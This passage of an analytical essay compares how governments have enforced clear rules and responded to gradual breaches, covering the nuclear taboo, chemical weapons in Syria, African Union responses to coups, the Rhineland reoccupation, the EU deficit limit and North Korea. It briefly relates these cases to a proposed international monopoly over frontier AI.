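China's and India's reactions are the most informative, because both countries stayed out of the Western sanctions and kept buying Russian oil. In October 2022 India's defense minister told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. In November President Xi Jinping met the German chancellor in Beijing and called on other countries to oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Later that month the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, issued a leaders' declaration that called the use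 or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

These statements helped enforce the taboo because they were public. Each government heard the others commit themselves, and Russia could no longer assume that its most important partners would treat nuclear use as a matter between only Moscow and the West. The rule was also simple, which helped twenty governments agree on a short sentence about nuclear weapons even though they disagreed about who was to blame for the war.

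But governments gave up almost nothing by making these statements. The G20 declaration named no penalty, and its sentence on nuclear weapons did not mention Russia, which accepted the text. Putin announced in March 2023 that he would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, days after he and Xi had jointly declared that nuclear powers should not deploy such weapons abroad. In November 2024 Russia widened the published conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. China and India kept trading with Russia.

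This is a poor record for the part of the sentence about threats. One reason is that threats come in degrees. A government can describe almost any warning as ordinary deterrence, which all nuclear powers practice, and others then have to decide how explicit a warning must be before it is inadmissible. A nuclear explosion over a Ukrainian army base would raise no such question, so the mild response to Russia's statements doesn't show that the response to an explosion would also have been mild.

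The Western response is hard to interpret too. The sanctions punished the invasion as a whole, so no one can tell what share of them, if any, was a response to the nuclear threats. American officials warned of catastrophic consequences if Russia used a nuclear weapon but did not say publicly what they would be. And Russia may have held back for other reasons, such as doubt that a nuclear strike would have helped its army much.

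Nuclear restraint has also survived fighting between two nuclear powers. India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days in May 2025, and neither used a nuclear weapon. Since each could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, deterrence explains their restraint about as well as a taboo does.

### A violation that has never happened

The record of nuclear restraint includes at least the ten occasions Schelling identified. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so a joint response to such use has never been tested, and the record puts no upper limit on how often one would fail. Schelling said of a limited nuclear experiment by India or Pakistan that "there is no history to tell us, or to tell them, what happens next".

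The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 does not show whether the prospect of collective punishment deterred leaders. If every leader had been sure that the world would unite against a nuclear attacker, nobody would have attacked and there would be no punishment to observe. The history would look the same if no punishment had been waiting and leaders had held back out of conscience, fear of retaliation or doubt about the weapon's usefulness. The private records show that some leaders expected condemnation, but they give much less reason to think that anyone expected several governments to accept large losses to punish a violator.

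Responding to nuclear use would be unusually dangerous, since the violator would be a nuclear power and might have more weapons to fire. In terms of the ten-state example, the cost of responding would be far above 3, and the states nearest the violator would bear most of it. Condemning the attack would be far less dangerous, and many governments might stop there.

Punishing a breach of the rule against chemical weapons could also break the rule against nuclear weapons. Schelling considered what would have happened in 1991 if Iraq had used chemical weapons with devastating effect on American troops. He was confident that if the president had thought it essential to go beyond conventional weapons, the military would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons, because those were what it had trained to use.

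Tannenwald thinks the taboo might survive a violation, as the taboo against child abuse survived the scandals in the Roman Catholic Church. But even on her account, which gives the taboo the most credit, its survival would depend partly on how other nations responded, and their joint response has never been tested.

### Using a weapon and having one

The taboo also covers a narrower act than most arms treaties do. Tannenwald notes that it does not entirely forbid states to acquire nuclear weapons or to prepare openly to use them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets five countries keep theirs pending complete disarmament.

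Schelling judged that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had succeeded better than most experts expected, and dozens of capable countries have never built one. Still, the line on possession has held less well than the line on use. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since 1968, and Israel is generally thought to have them, but no country has used one in war since 1945.

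Part of the difference is that the taboo restricts a government less than a ban on possession does. A country with nuclear weapons can obey the taboo for decades and give up little, because it would want to use them only in a rare emergency. It also keeps most of their value. Schelling observed that nuclear powers have successfully used their weapons for influence, by deterring attacks. A country that obeys a ban on possession goes without that influence every day.

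Nuclear use is also easier to recognize than a weapons program. The whole world would learn of a nuclear explosion in a war within hours, but by the time outsiders are sure that a nuclear program is meant for weapons, the country may already have a bomb to deter them.

An international monopoly over frontier AI would ban development and possession, so its closest nuclear precedent is the effort to stop countries from building the bomb, rather than nuclear-armed countries' long record of not using it.

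## Two comparisons of clear and gradual breaches: chemical weapons in Syria and attacks on constitutional rule

Governments have repeatedly had to decide how to respond to the use of chemical weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, because the Syrian government gassed its opponents many times during the civil war that began in 2011. In the same war, it killed far more people with shells and bombs. African governments have similarly faced both soldiers who overthrew constitutional governments overnight and elected presidents who undermined constitutional rule over several years. In both areas, the abrupt and gradual breaches often happened in the same country, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

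### Obama's red line and the first small attacks

On 20 August 2012, President Obama told reporters that his red line in Syria was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would change his calculus on entering the war (Atlantic Council). Activists cited in Klapper's *Obama calls WMD his 'red line' in Syria* (2012) estimated that the war had already killed some 20,000 people. Obama had never said how many deaths from conventional weapons would bring the United States into the war, and it is hard to think of a number he could have chosen.

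His statement was less definite than the flat ban people remember. It didn't specify how much "a whole bunch" was, or what he would do if his calculus changed. The Geneva Protocol, which Syria had joined in 1968, was stricter than his wording because it makes no exception for small amounts.

The first attacks to get international attention were small. On 19 March 2013, an attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, killed roughly twenty people, including soldiers, and the government and the rebels blamed each other. UN News' *UN team finds ‘credible information’ on more cases of chemical weapons use* (2013) reports that a United Nations team later collected credible information that chemical weapons were used there, but could not independently verify their release.

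Governments reported sixteen incidents to the UN. In its final report, released in December 2013, the UN team said that the information on only seven was good enough to investigate further. The American Society of International Law (ASIL 2013) notes that the team could not corroborate two of the seven. The team had a mandate to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not to determine who.

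American officials told Congress in April 2013 that the intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. In June the White House said it was now confident, and estimated that such attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. It promised the rebels military support but did not attack Syria. The response may have been modest because Obama had drawn his line at "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons or because of doubts about the evidence, and the record fits both explanations equally well.

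### Ghouta and the disarmament deal

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. VOA reported that the attack killed more than 1,000 people. The American government put the figure at 1,429, and some other counts were lower. UN inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate the earlier incidents. EA WorldView's *The Conclusions of the Final Report of the UN Mission* includes their finding of "clear and convincing evidence" of a relatively large attack on civilians. The inspectors had recovered rockets containing sarin and found sarin in the ground near the impact sites.

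The United States, Britain and France accused the Syrian government of the attack, while Russia accused the rebels. Nobody defended the attack as lawful, so they argued about who had fired the rockets, roughly as one would expect under a flat prohibition.

British members of parliament readily agreed that the act was forbidden but would not commit their country to a response. On 29 August the government asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle, and lost by 285 votes to 272. The opposition's motion, which also condemned the use of chemical weapons, failed too. Members doubted the evidence against President Assad's government, remembered the false intelligence that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and feared another long war.

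Two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress for approval, which he looked unlikely to get. Legal Insurrection's *Two Red Lines* (2013), a post on a blog hostile to him, quotes his remark in early September that "The international community's credibility is on the line." He had set the red line in 2012 as a US position, and was now presenting it as the international community's. But of the countries able to strike Syria, only France was ready to join him.

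Secretary of State John Kerry then remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over his chemical weapons, and Russia took up the idea the same day. On 27 September 2013, the Security Council unanimously approved a disarmament plan in Resolution 2118. *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, credits Russia with resolving the crisis. This is partly true, but Syria would have had little reason to agree without the American threat.

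The resolution assigned no blame for Ghouta, so Russia could vote for it and keep blaming the rebels. The Council also promised measures if Syria did not comply, but it would have had to vote on them, and Russia had a veto.

Removing the stockpile was a collective response. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals out of the country, Russian and Chinese warships helped to escort them, and an American ship neutralized the most dangerous ones at sea. The last of about 1,300 tonnes left Syria in June 2014. No other response in the war brought together so many governments that otherwise disagreed. Cooperation was easier because none of them had to fight and the Syrian government had consented.

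However, Syria had not declared everything. It joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, and declared 26 locations to it. The OPCW now has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

### Chlorine, missiles and a lost vote

In the spring of 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left Syria, helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel-held towns. Each attack killed few people, and many killed nobody.

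The line between legal and illegal is less clear for chlorine than for sarin. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so a hidden stockpile is by itself strong evidence of a violation. But waterworks everywhere use chlorine, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries keep it and forbids only its use as a weapon. The consultants of 1946 faced the same problem with national plutonium plants. Dropping chlorine on a town is plainly a violation, but the gas disperses quickly, and investigators who arrive weeks later have to work out what the barrel contained.

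By late 2016 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. The United States blacklisted 18 Syrian officials in January 2017, but the three proven violations had almost no other consequences. In February Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have imposed sanctions for the attacks.

On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later, President Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the air base from which American officials said the attack had been launched. He did not wait for an international finding on who was responsible. The joint team did not blame the Syrian government until October.

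A year later, on 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack on Douma killed 43 people by the OPCW's eventual count. Russia called the attack staged. Within a week, the United States, Britain and France hit three chemical weapons sites with about a hundred missiles, again before the inspectors had reported. The OPCW did not formally attribute the attack to the Syrian air force until January 2023.

These strikes are weak evidence about coalitions, because one country carried out the first and three close allies carried out the second. In the ten-state example, a clear line made no difference to a state that could succeed alone, and the United States could destroy a few buildings without help. It also had its own intelligence, so it did not need a finding that other governments accepted.

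The broadest formal punishment came in April 2021, when the OPCW's members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW votes to suspend Syria's rights* reports 87 votes in favor, 15 against and 34 abstentions. The other 57 members didn't vote, so fewer than half of the 193 members supported the penalty. The vote concerned three sarin and chlorine attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017.

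According to Diplomat Magazine, Syria lost its vote in the organization and its right to stand for the Executive Council or hold office. No member state had ever received such a penalty, the Associated Press notes. The penalty took four years and required no government to give up trade, money or troops.

### How governments responded to bombs and shells

Foreign governments did respond to killings with conventional weapons. By November 2011, when the UN counted about 3,500 dead, the Arab League had suspended Syria's participation, and the European Union had stopped buying Syrian oil, most of which it used to import. These measures probably cost the governments that imposed them more than anything they later did about chemical weapons. Governments can evidently act together against harm that builds up gradually, even if they have not promised to act once it reaches a set level.

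Western governments would not use force in response to conventional killing. The UN human rights office estimates that more than 306,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the war. Chemical attacks killed perhaps 2,000 people, less than 1 percent of that figure, yet they prompted the only Western strikes meant to punish Assad's government. The table compares some of the attacks, with approximate death tolls.

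| Attack | Weapon | People killed | Main response in the following weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houla, May 2012 | Shells, guns and knives | 108 | Western governments expelled Syrian diplomats |
| Khan al-Asal, March 2013 | Nerve agent | About 20 | UN investigation |
| Ghouta, August 2013 | Sarin | More than 1,000 | Threat of force, then disarmament |
| Latamenah, March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Very few | None of any weight |
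| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | More than 80 | American missile strike |
| Eastern Ghouta, February–March 2018 | Bombs and shells | More than 1,000 | Security Council demand for a ceasefire |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | 43 | American, British and French missile strikes |

The attacks of 2018 make it hard to believe that governments reacted to the number of people killed in one night at Ghouta and not to the gas. Douma is in eastern Ghouta, so the bombardment and the gas attack hit the same area within weeks of each other, and the same leaders decided how to respond. The bombardment killed over twenty times as many people, yet the gas attack drew the stronger response. Doubt about who was responsible doesn't explain this either, because only the Syrian government and its Russian ally were bombing eastern Ghouta from the air, whereas the facts at Douma were in dispute.

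The difficulty and risk of military action explain more. Three governments could destroy three chemical sites in one night and end the operation there, but stopping the bombardment would have meant fighting the Syrian air force and perhaps the Russian one. They also had selfish reasons to care about gas, since it threatens their own soldiers and their allies, including Israel, which Obama had mentioned when he set his red line.

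But enforcement was easy partly because the line was clear. Assad could give up gas without losing the war, so outside governments could demand that he do so, strike once if he refused, and stop. If they had demanded that he kill fewer people with shells, they would have had to decide how many fewer and in which towns, with no clear point at which to stop. Perhaps no government seriously made that demand because none could say what would satisfy it.

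Latamenah is a counterexample. The Syrian air force last used sarin there five days before it attacked Khan Shaykhun, in the same part of the country. The Latamenah attack killed almost nobody and got little attention abroad, and no country launched missiles in response. Participants in the experiments by Yoeli and colleagues reacted mainly to the first death, but Western governments ignored small gas attacks and responded to large ones that got heavy news coverage.

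After allowing for these differences, the ban on gas seems to have been nearly necessary for the use of force in Syria, but far from sufficient. The evidence is thin because it consists of only three decisions, made in 2013, 2017 and 2018 by two American presidents and a few allies.

The responses achieved something, but less than hoped. Syria lost most of its stockpile, and no later attack killed as many people as Ghouta. The 2017 strike did not prevent the Douma attack. Confirmed attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes, though by then the government had recaptured most of the towns it had attacked with gas. The OPCW's penalty, meant to influence Assad's government, was still in force when rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new authorities opened undeclared sites, where inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional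 Rights* recounts that the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal that 67 states sponsored.

### Africa's rule against unconstitutional changes of government

In July 2000, African heads of state agreed in Lomé, Togo, on a definition of an unconstitutional change of government. According to ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution institute, the Lomé Declaration covers coups against elected governments, seizures of power by mercenaries, rebels or dissident groups, and incumbents who refuse to leave after losing an election. The other states would condemn the act, suspend the country from their joint decisions and give it six months to restore constitutional rule. The African Union (AU), which replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002, kept the rule.

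The Lomé list did not cover presidents changing the constitution to stay in office. The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance (2007) formally filled this gap by adding any amendment that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government". Whether an amendment does so is a matter of degree, because every constitution allows some amendments.

Nyinevi and Fosu's *The African Union's Prohibition of Unconstitutional Changes of Government* (2023) examined how the AU applied these rules from 2001 to 2022 and found it consistent only on coups and other violent overthrows. According to their figures, reported in allAfrica's *Africa's Power Grabs Are Rising*, the AU strictly enforced its sanctions in 17 of 20 coups. They found no direct AU response in six cases of constitutional manipulation and a mixed response in four cases where an incumbent tried to stay on after losing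 an election.

If the 17 responses had fallen at random among the 26 coups and manipulations, the probability that none of the six manipulations drew a response would have been about 1 in 2,700. The cases aren't fully independent, but chance is a poor explanation for this pattern.

The figure of six is open to argument. *Constitutional coups predispose states to military coups*, from the Institute for Security Studies, counts 24 attempts to amend constitutions to extend power between 2002 and 2023, of which 19 succeeded. The two counts cover almost identical periods, so most of the difference must come from what the researchers chose to count. If researchers with time to study the question can't agree on how many breaches there were, governments with reasons to ignore them are unlikely to agree either.

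The pattern has held since. *Coup d’état continues to surge* (Dersso and Shewadeg 2025) counts eleven coups in nine African states from 2020 to the end of 2025. The AU suspended eight of the nine states. It can also act quickly, as it did when it suspended Sudan two days after the army seized power on 25 October 2021 (Saeed 2026, *AU’s Strategic Options for Sudan’s Reinstatement*). The AU’s Peace and Security Council decides for the whole organization, so no government has to guess what the others will do.

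Chad is the exception among the nine. When President Idriss Déby died in April 2021, a military council suspended the constitution and installed his son. Dersso and Shewadeg think the takeover plainly met the AU's criteria. The members of the Peace and Security Council could see the breach, but they gave Chad "exceptional treatment" because it was a front-line partner against terrorism.

Gradual breaches drew a much weaker response than clear ones. The Wilson Center reports that the African Union did not oppose the Central African Republic's 2023 referendum, which abolished presidential term limits, and that it stayed silent in July 2021 when Tunisia's elected president suspended the constitution and began to rule by decree.

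Guinea allows a comparison within one country. In 2020 President Alpha Condé used a referendum to reset his term limit, and many protesters died opposing it. In September 2021 soldiers overthrew him, partly on the pretext of that referendum. The AU suspended Guinea within days of the coup, though it had taken no comparable action over the referendum. Guinea was as poor and as dependent on its neighbors in 2020 as in 2021, so its wealth and alliances can't explain the difference.

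### Weak governments and nervous presidents

However, Condé was an established president in 2020, while the officers who replaced him had been in power for only days. A new junta has few allies, no recognized mandate and often rivals within the army, so outsiders may expect pressure to work.

Statistical work on Western sanctions supports this suspicion. *Are All Dictators Equal?* (von Soest and Wahman 2013) examines when the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on authoritarian states over democracy or human rights between 1990 and 2010. Vulnerable countries were more likely to be targeted. Poverty and high inflation raised the odds of American sanctions, while popular protest raised the odds of European ones.

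Their results also show that governments respond to degrees of repression, not only to clear breaches. A one-point fall on a ten-point democracy scale was associated with about 75 percent higher odds of American sanctions, and the European figure was nearly the same. A persistently low score mattered as well. However, the score can't distinguish a coup from any other cause of a sudden fall.

The journal version, *Not all dictators are equal* (2014), does consider coups as a trigger. It finds that Western governments were most likely to respond to coups, and that a target's poverty, isolation and political alignment mattered especially when the trigger was weaker, such as a controversial election. Governments are therefore less free to excuse their friends when a breach is flagrant. This is some of the better evidence that clarity has an effect, although coups are also more drastic than controversial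 elections, and the study can't fully separate the effect of severity from that of clarity.

Incumbents who lose elections and refuse to leave provide another check, since they are not new and usually not weak. Laurent Gbagbo stayed on in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 after the UN had certified his opponent's victory, and the AU supported an international effort to remove him. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia for 22 years, lost in December 2016, conceded on television, and then changed his mind. The AU declared that it would not recognize him, and he left after West African troops crossed the border in January 2017. Both men had plainly lost, whereas Ali Bongo claimed a narrow and doubtful victory in Gabon in 2016, and the AU took no concrete action against him.

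This suggests that a clear breach can bring a response even against an established ruler. But The Gambia is tiny and Senegal surrounds it on three sides, so removing Jammeh was about as easy as such an operation can be.

The most serious rival explanation is that the presidents who set AU policy act in their own interest. Any of them could be the victim of a coup, and quite a few would like another term, so they gain personally from punishing soldiers but would lose from punishing one another for changing constitutions. West African leaders discussed a regional two-term limit in 2015 and could not agree on one. Such a limit would have been clear, so the rule on gradual breaches is vague partly because the leaders who adopted it preferred it that way.

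Two cases help to separate the effect of clarity from that of self-interest. In Burundi in 2015, President Pierre Nkurunziza ran for a third term, breaking what the Africa Center calls an explicit two-term limit. He argued that his first term didn't count because parliament had elected him, and the constitutional court agreed. When the killing that followed got worse, the AU threatened to send troops but then dropped the plan, and it never suspended Burundi.

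In Madagascar in October 2025, an elite army unit sided with protesters and the president fled. The High Constitutional Court declared his office vacant and gave power to a colonel. Saeed and Weldemariam point out in *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* that the AU suspended Madagascar, while the regional organization for southern Africa declined to. A court had backed each of the two rulers, but the AU punished only the soldier. Its members seem to have responded more to whether a ruler was a soldier than to how clearly the law had been breached.

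Clarity probably still has some effect of its own, because Jammeh and Gbagbo's fellow presidents turned against them. But the interests of presidents and the weakness of juntas could explain most of the gap between 17 out of 20 and none out of six. These data don't allow a more precise estimate of each factor's share.

The record of the Organization of American States suggests a similar pattern, though from fewer cases. After soldiers put the president of Honduras on a plane to Costa Rica in June 2009, the other members voted unanimously within a week to suspend Honduras. They never suspended Venezuela, whose government took years to strip the elected legislature of its powers. A resolution criticizing Venezuela got 19 votes in June 2018, five short of the 24 needed for suspension. But Honduras was also poor and isolated, while Venezuela had long supplied several Caribbean members with cheap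 oil.

### What suspension achieved

Suspending a country from the AU demands little of the governments that vote for it, so the high rate of suspension is better evidence that they recognized coups as breaches than that they had much political will. After the July 2023 coup in Niger, West African states went further by closing borders, freezing assets and threatening to invade. They did not invade, and they lifted most of the sanctions within seven months. General Abdourahamane Tiani still runs Niger, and the president he overthrew is still in detention, according to AFP's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026). Nigeria sent aircraft and troops against a coup attempt in Benin in December 2025, but Benin's elected government was still in office and had asked for help.

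Evidence from a longer period gives more support to the view that outside pressure works. In *Coups and Democracy*, Marinov and Goemans (2014) found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most later ones led to competitive elections. Countries that depended heavily on Western aid changed first. Successful coups also became rarer in Africa. Fosu and Nyinevi count 80 in sub-Saharan Africa between 1956 and 2001, about 1.7 a year, and 20 across the whole continent from 2001 to 2022, about 0.9 a year.

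By Dersso and Shewadeg's count, the rate was back to about 1.8 a year from 2020 to 2025, although the AU was suspending nearly every offender. Suspension alone evidently doesn't deter officers who want power. Saeed thinks the AU has also lost influence over Sudan's civil war by excluding the government. Sudan's foreign minister, in allAfrica's *Foreign Minister*, now calls the suspension hasty and the 2021 takeover a correction, so even a coup that the AU condemned two days after it happened can be presented as legitimate five years later.

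Dersso and Shewadeg blame the return of coups partly on what happens after the AU suspends a country. Article 25(4) of the 2007 Charter clearly bars coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to restore constitutional order, but the AU has stopped applying it. Chad's military ruler won the presidency in 2024. The officer who led Gabon's coup won about 90 percent of the vote in April 2025, and the AU readmitted Gabon. Guinea's coup leader took office as elected president on 17 January 2026, and Saeed and Weldemariam note that the Peace and Security Council congratulated him and lifted the suspension five days later. An officer planning a coup today can expect the AU to suspend his country within days and readmit it once he has won an election.

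## Clear violations that went unanswered

When Chad's army took power in 2021, the African Union's members could see that it was a coup, and they excused it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had warned about this kind of outcome in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Experts were then debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they had neglected what anyone would do after detecting one.

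*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes Iklé's main point that even near-certain detection won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

Suppose hypothetically that inspectors catch 90 percent of violations, but other governments respond to only 20 percent of those they know about. A violator then faces an 18 percent chance of a response. Perfect inspectors would raise that chance to only 20 percent, while governments that responded 60 percent of the time would raise it to 54 percent, even with the original inspectors.

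Deterrence also depends on what the response does. Iklé called a response restorative if it only puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. The violator then loses only what it gained, so cheating is worth a try unless a response is certain. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the response instead leaves the violator worse off than before it cheated, by as much as it had hoped to gain, cheating brings an expected loss once the chance of a response passes one half.

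But punishment is a burden on the country that imposes it. In an earlier study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), Iklé had considered whether world opinion might punish violators instead. Roberts reports that by 1961 he was especially skeptical of this, partly because the public's "memory is so short". That left the injured country to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", spending more on defense and accepting a more dangerous arms race.

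### Why the injured government hesitates

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who opposed the SALT arms treaties with the Soviet Union, restated Iklé's reasons for pessimism in an article that Reagan's national security adviser urged the president to read. The article is in *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), a folder of White House papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. Wallop wrote as an advocate, but his account of the politics is persuasive.

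A violator seldom confesses, so politicians worry that their evidence won't convince the public. Those who staked their reputations on the agreement don't want voters to think it has failed. And a leader who announces a violation has to propose a response, which will probably be more expensive and more frightening than carrying on as before. Wallop says that Iklé cited Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him quiet about German violations. But Baldwin was explaining, in a speech in November 1936, why he had not asked voters for rearmament sooner, so the example is less direct than Wallop suggests.

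Governments can also tell themselves that talks will eventually settle the matter and that now is a bad time to accuse anyone. Having allies makes this easier, because each government can cite the others' reluctance to justify its own.

Roberts adds that enforcement became harder as arms control spread from two superpowers to most of the world, because many parties to a global treaty lose nothing when a distant country breaks it. He observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Such governments may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

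A clear rule helps with the first of these reasons because it gives politicians an easier case to present, but it does little about the rest. A government that fears the consequences of a new policy will fear them just as much when the violation is obvious, and perhaps more, because it has lost an excuse for waiting.

### German troops in the Rhineland

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to keep or assemble troops west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometers of its east bank. The threshold was qualitative, since no troops were allowed at all. Germany signed Versailles under duress, but it voluntarily accepted the demilitarized zone again in the Locarno treaty of 1925. Britain and Italy guaranteed the arrangement, as *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence* explains in its introduction to the crisis.

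On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent some 20,000 soldiers into the Rhineland, without hiding them or claiming that they were police. According to Hansard (1936), the record of the British Parliament, the German government argued that a new pact between France and the Soviet Union had destroyed the Locarno system, so Germany was no longer bound. Even under a clear rule, then, a violator has one legal defense left, which is to admit the act and say that the rule has lapsed.

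Nobody else accepted this. On 19 March the Council of the League of Nations declared that Germany had broken the treaty. Within twelve days other governments had detected the act and publicly agreed that it was a violation, but they did nothing to reverse it.

British records show why Britain did not act when Germany reoccupied the Rhineland. The National Archives' *The German Occupation of the Rhineland* (2008) draws on the minutes of a Cabinet meeting on 11 March, and the agenda in the UK Cabinet's *Cabinet 18 (36)* (1936) lists only the Rhineland. The ministers in charge of the armed forces reported that the army, navy, air force and anti-aircraft defenses were all in a poor state. According to an extract published by The National Archives, the public strongly opposed military action, and "perhaps most people" did not see why the Germans should not reoccupy the Rhineland.

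The ministers worried most about being asked to keep their promise. Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, expected France and Belgium to go to the League and then take military measures if Germany still refused to leave the Rhineland. They would ask Britain to join them, and the minutes quoted by The National Archives record that "we should be in an impossible position if we refused". The rule was clear enough to leave Britain without a respectable excuse for refusing, so the government tried to avoid being asked.

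The Locarno treaty made this easier. Its ban on troops was absolute, but the duty to respond depended on several judgments. The guarantors had to come to France's aid at once only if they were satisfied that a flagrant violation was an unprovoked act of aggression and that immediate action was necessary. Eden told the House of Commons on 9 March that there was "no reason to suppose that the present German action implies a threat of hostilities", according to Papers Past's *Mr Eden Speaks*, a press report of the debate. If there was no threat, it was hard to argue that immediate action was necessary.

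France had more at stake and a larger army, but the army had no plan for a limited advance. Its commander, General Maurice Gamelin, wanted mobilization before any serious move, and an election was seven weeks away. Langworth writes in *Churchill and the Rhineland* that Gamelin and his colleagues were more concerned with stopping an invasion of France. Baldwin believed that France would not act, with or without Britain, while the French foreign minister, Pierre Flandin, came to London to ask for British support. Each government could blame the other for its own inaction, much as Iklé later described.

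A response might have worked. According to History Today's *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*, Hitler briefly lost his nerve on 5 March and talked of postponing or canceling the operation because he imagined that Britain and France had learned of it. He evidently thought their reaction mattered, though this doesn't prove that he would have retreated under fire.

The response to earlier German breaches had given Hitler little reason to expect Britain and France to act together in 1936. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) finds that Germany complied more in the 1920s when the two countries did so, and that the threat of military occupation was the most effective sanction in the short term. But both were tired of enforcement by 1927, and when Hitler openly renounced the limits on his armed forces in 1935, they only protested.

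The case also shows a limit to Schelling's argument that an arbitrary line can work if each side expects the other to stop there. A democracy that has to send soldiers to defend a line needs voters who think the line is worth defending, and in 1936 much of the British public thought Germany was only moving troops within its own country.

### The European Union's deficit limit

The EU's budget rules help test this explanation, because enforcing them could not start a war. The treaties limit a government's annual deficit to 3 percent of gross domestic product. The limit is a point on a scale, but a public statistical system measures deficits, much like the digital thermometer in the square that Hoffman and colleagues described. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, a euro-area country that exceeded the limit and failed to correct its deficit would first have to make a deposit, which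 could later become a fine. Germany had pressed for the pact because it feared that other countries would borrow too much.

The deficits of Germany and France both exceeded 3 percent of GDP in 2002 and reached about 4 percent in 2003. The Council, where national finance ministers vote, formally declared Germany's deficit excessive in January 2003 and France's in June. That autumn the European Commission recommended giving both governments formal notice to cut their deficits, the last step before sanctions. The sanctions could reach half a percent of GDP a year, or roughly €11 billion for Germany.

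On 25 November 2003 the Commission's proposals failed to win the required majority. The ministers instead adopted conclusions that held the procedures "in abeyance", over the opposition of the Netherlands, Spain, Austria and Finland. They wrote that growth had been weaker than expected, that cutting deficits too fast might harm the recovery, and that both governments had promised to get below 3 percent by 2005.

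These reasons had some merit, since fining a government for borrowing too much makes it borrow more. But the voting rules help explain why the ministers found them convincing. France and Germany couldn't vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's. Several other governments were close to the limit and could expect to need the same leniency. Like the African presidents who judged one another's constitutional amendments, the ministers were less independent than a court.

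The Commission sued the Council. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the Council's conclusions because the ministers had departed from the treaty's procedure, but it also held that they had been free not to adopt the Commission's proposals. The court could therefore stop the governments from inventing a new way to avoid enforcement, but it couldn't make them enforce the pact. In 2005 the governments loosened the pact by adding to the circumstances that could excuse a temporary excess.

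After the euro crisis, the EU tried again with a stronger voting rule. Since 2011, a proposed fine on a euro-area country takes effect unless a qualified majority votes it down, so a few friendly governments can no longer block it. The first test came in 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits. This time the Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the Council accepted. The new rule had moved the decision to the Commission, which did not want to punish anyone either. In 2024 the Council opened procedures against seven more countries, including France, but the EU had still not fined a government for exceeding the deficit limit.

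### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it with one day to go, and then announced in January 2003 that it was using the remaining day. According to Koch and colleagues, the United States and its partners had agreed in 1994 to provide energy and economic benefits in return for compliance, but the deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials learned of a secret enrichment program.

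Like Germany in 1936, North Korea claimed the rule no longer bound it, though unlike Germany it could cite an exit clause. The other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already reported North Korea to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement. The Council discussed the withdrawal in April 2003 but took no action, because China and Russia would not support any.

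North Korea announced its nuclear test of 9 October 2006 in advance, so there was no room for argument about what it was doing. China's foreign ministry said that North Korea had "brazenly" ignored the opposition of the international community. Five days later the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions on arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods.

This violation drew a response, but one far too small to reverse it. The resolution excluded military force, and China said it would not stop North Korean ships to inspect them. Trade between China and North Korea more than tripled over the next five years. Four months after the test, the United States and its partners agreed to supply fuel oil if North Korea shut down its reactor. Koch and colleagues describe a series of further American concessions, which failed. North Korea conducted a second test in May 2009.

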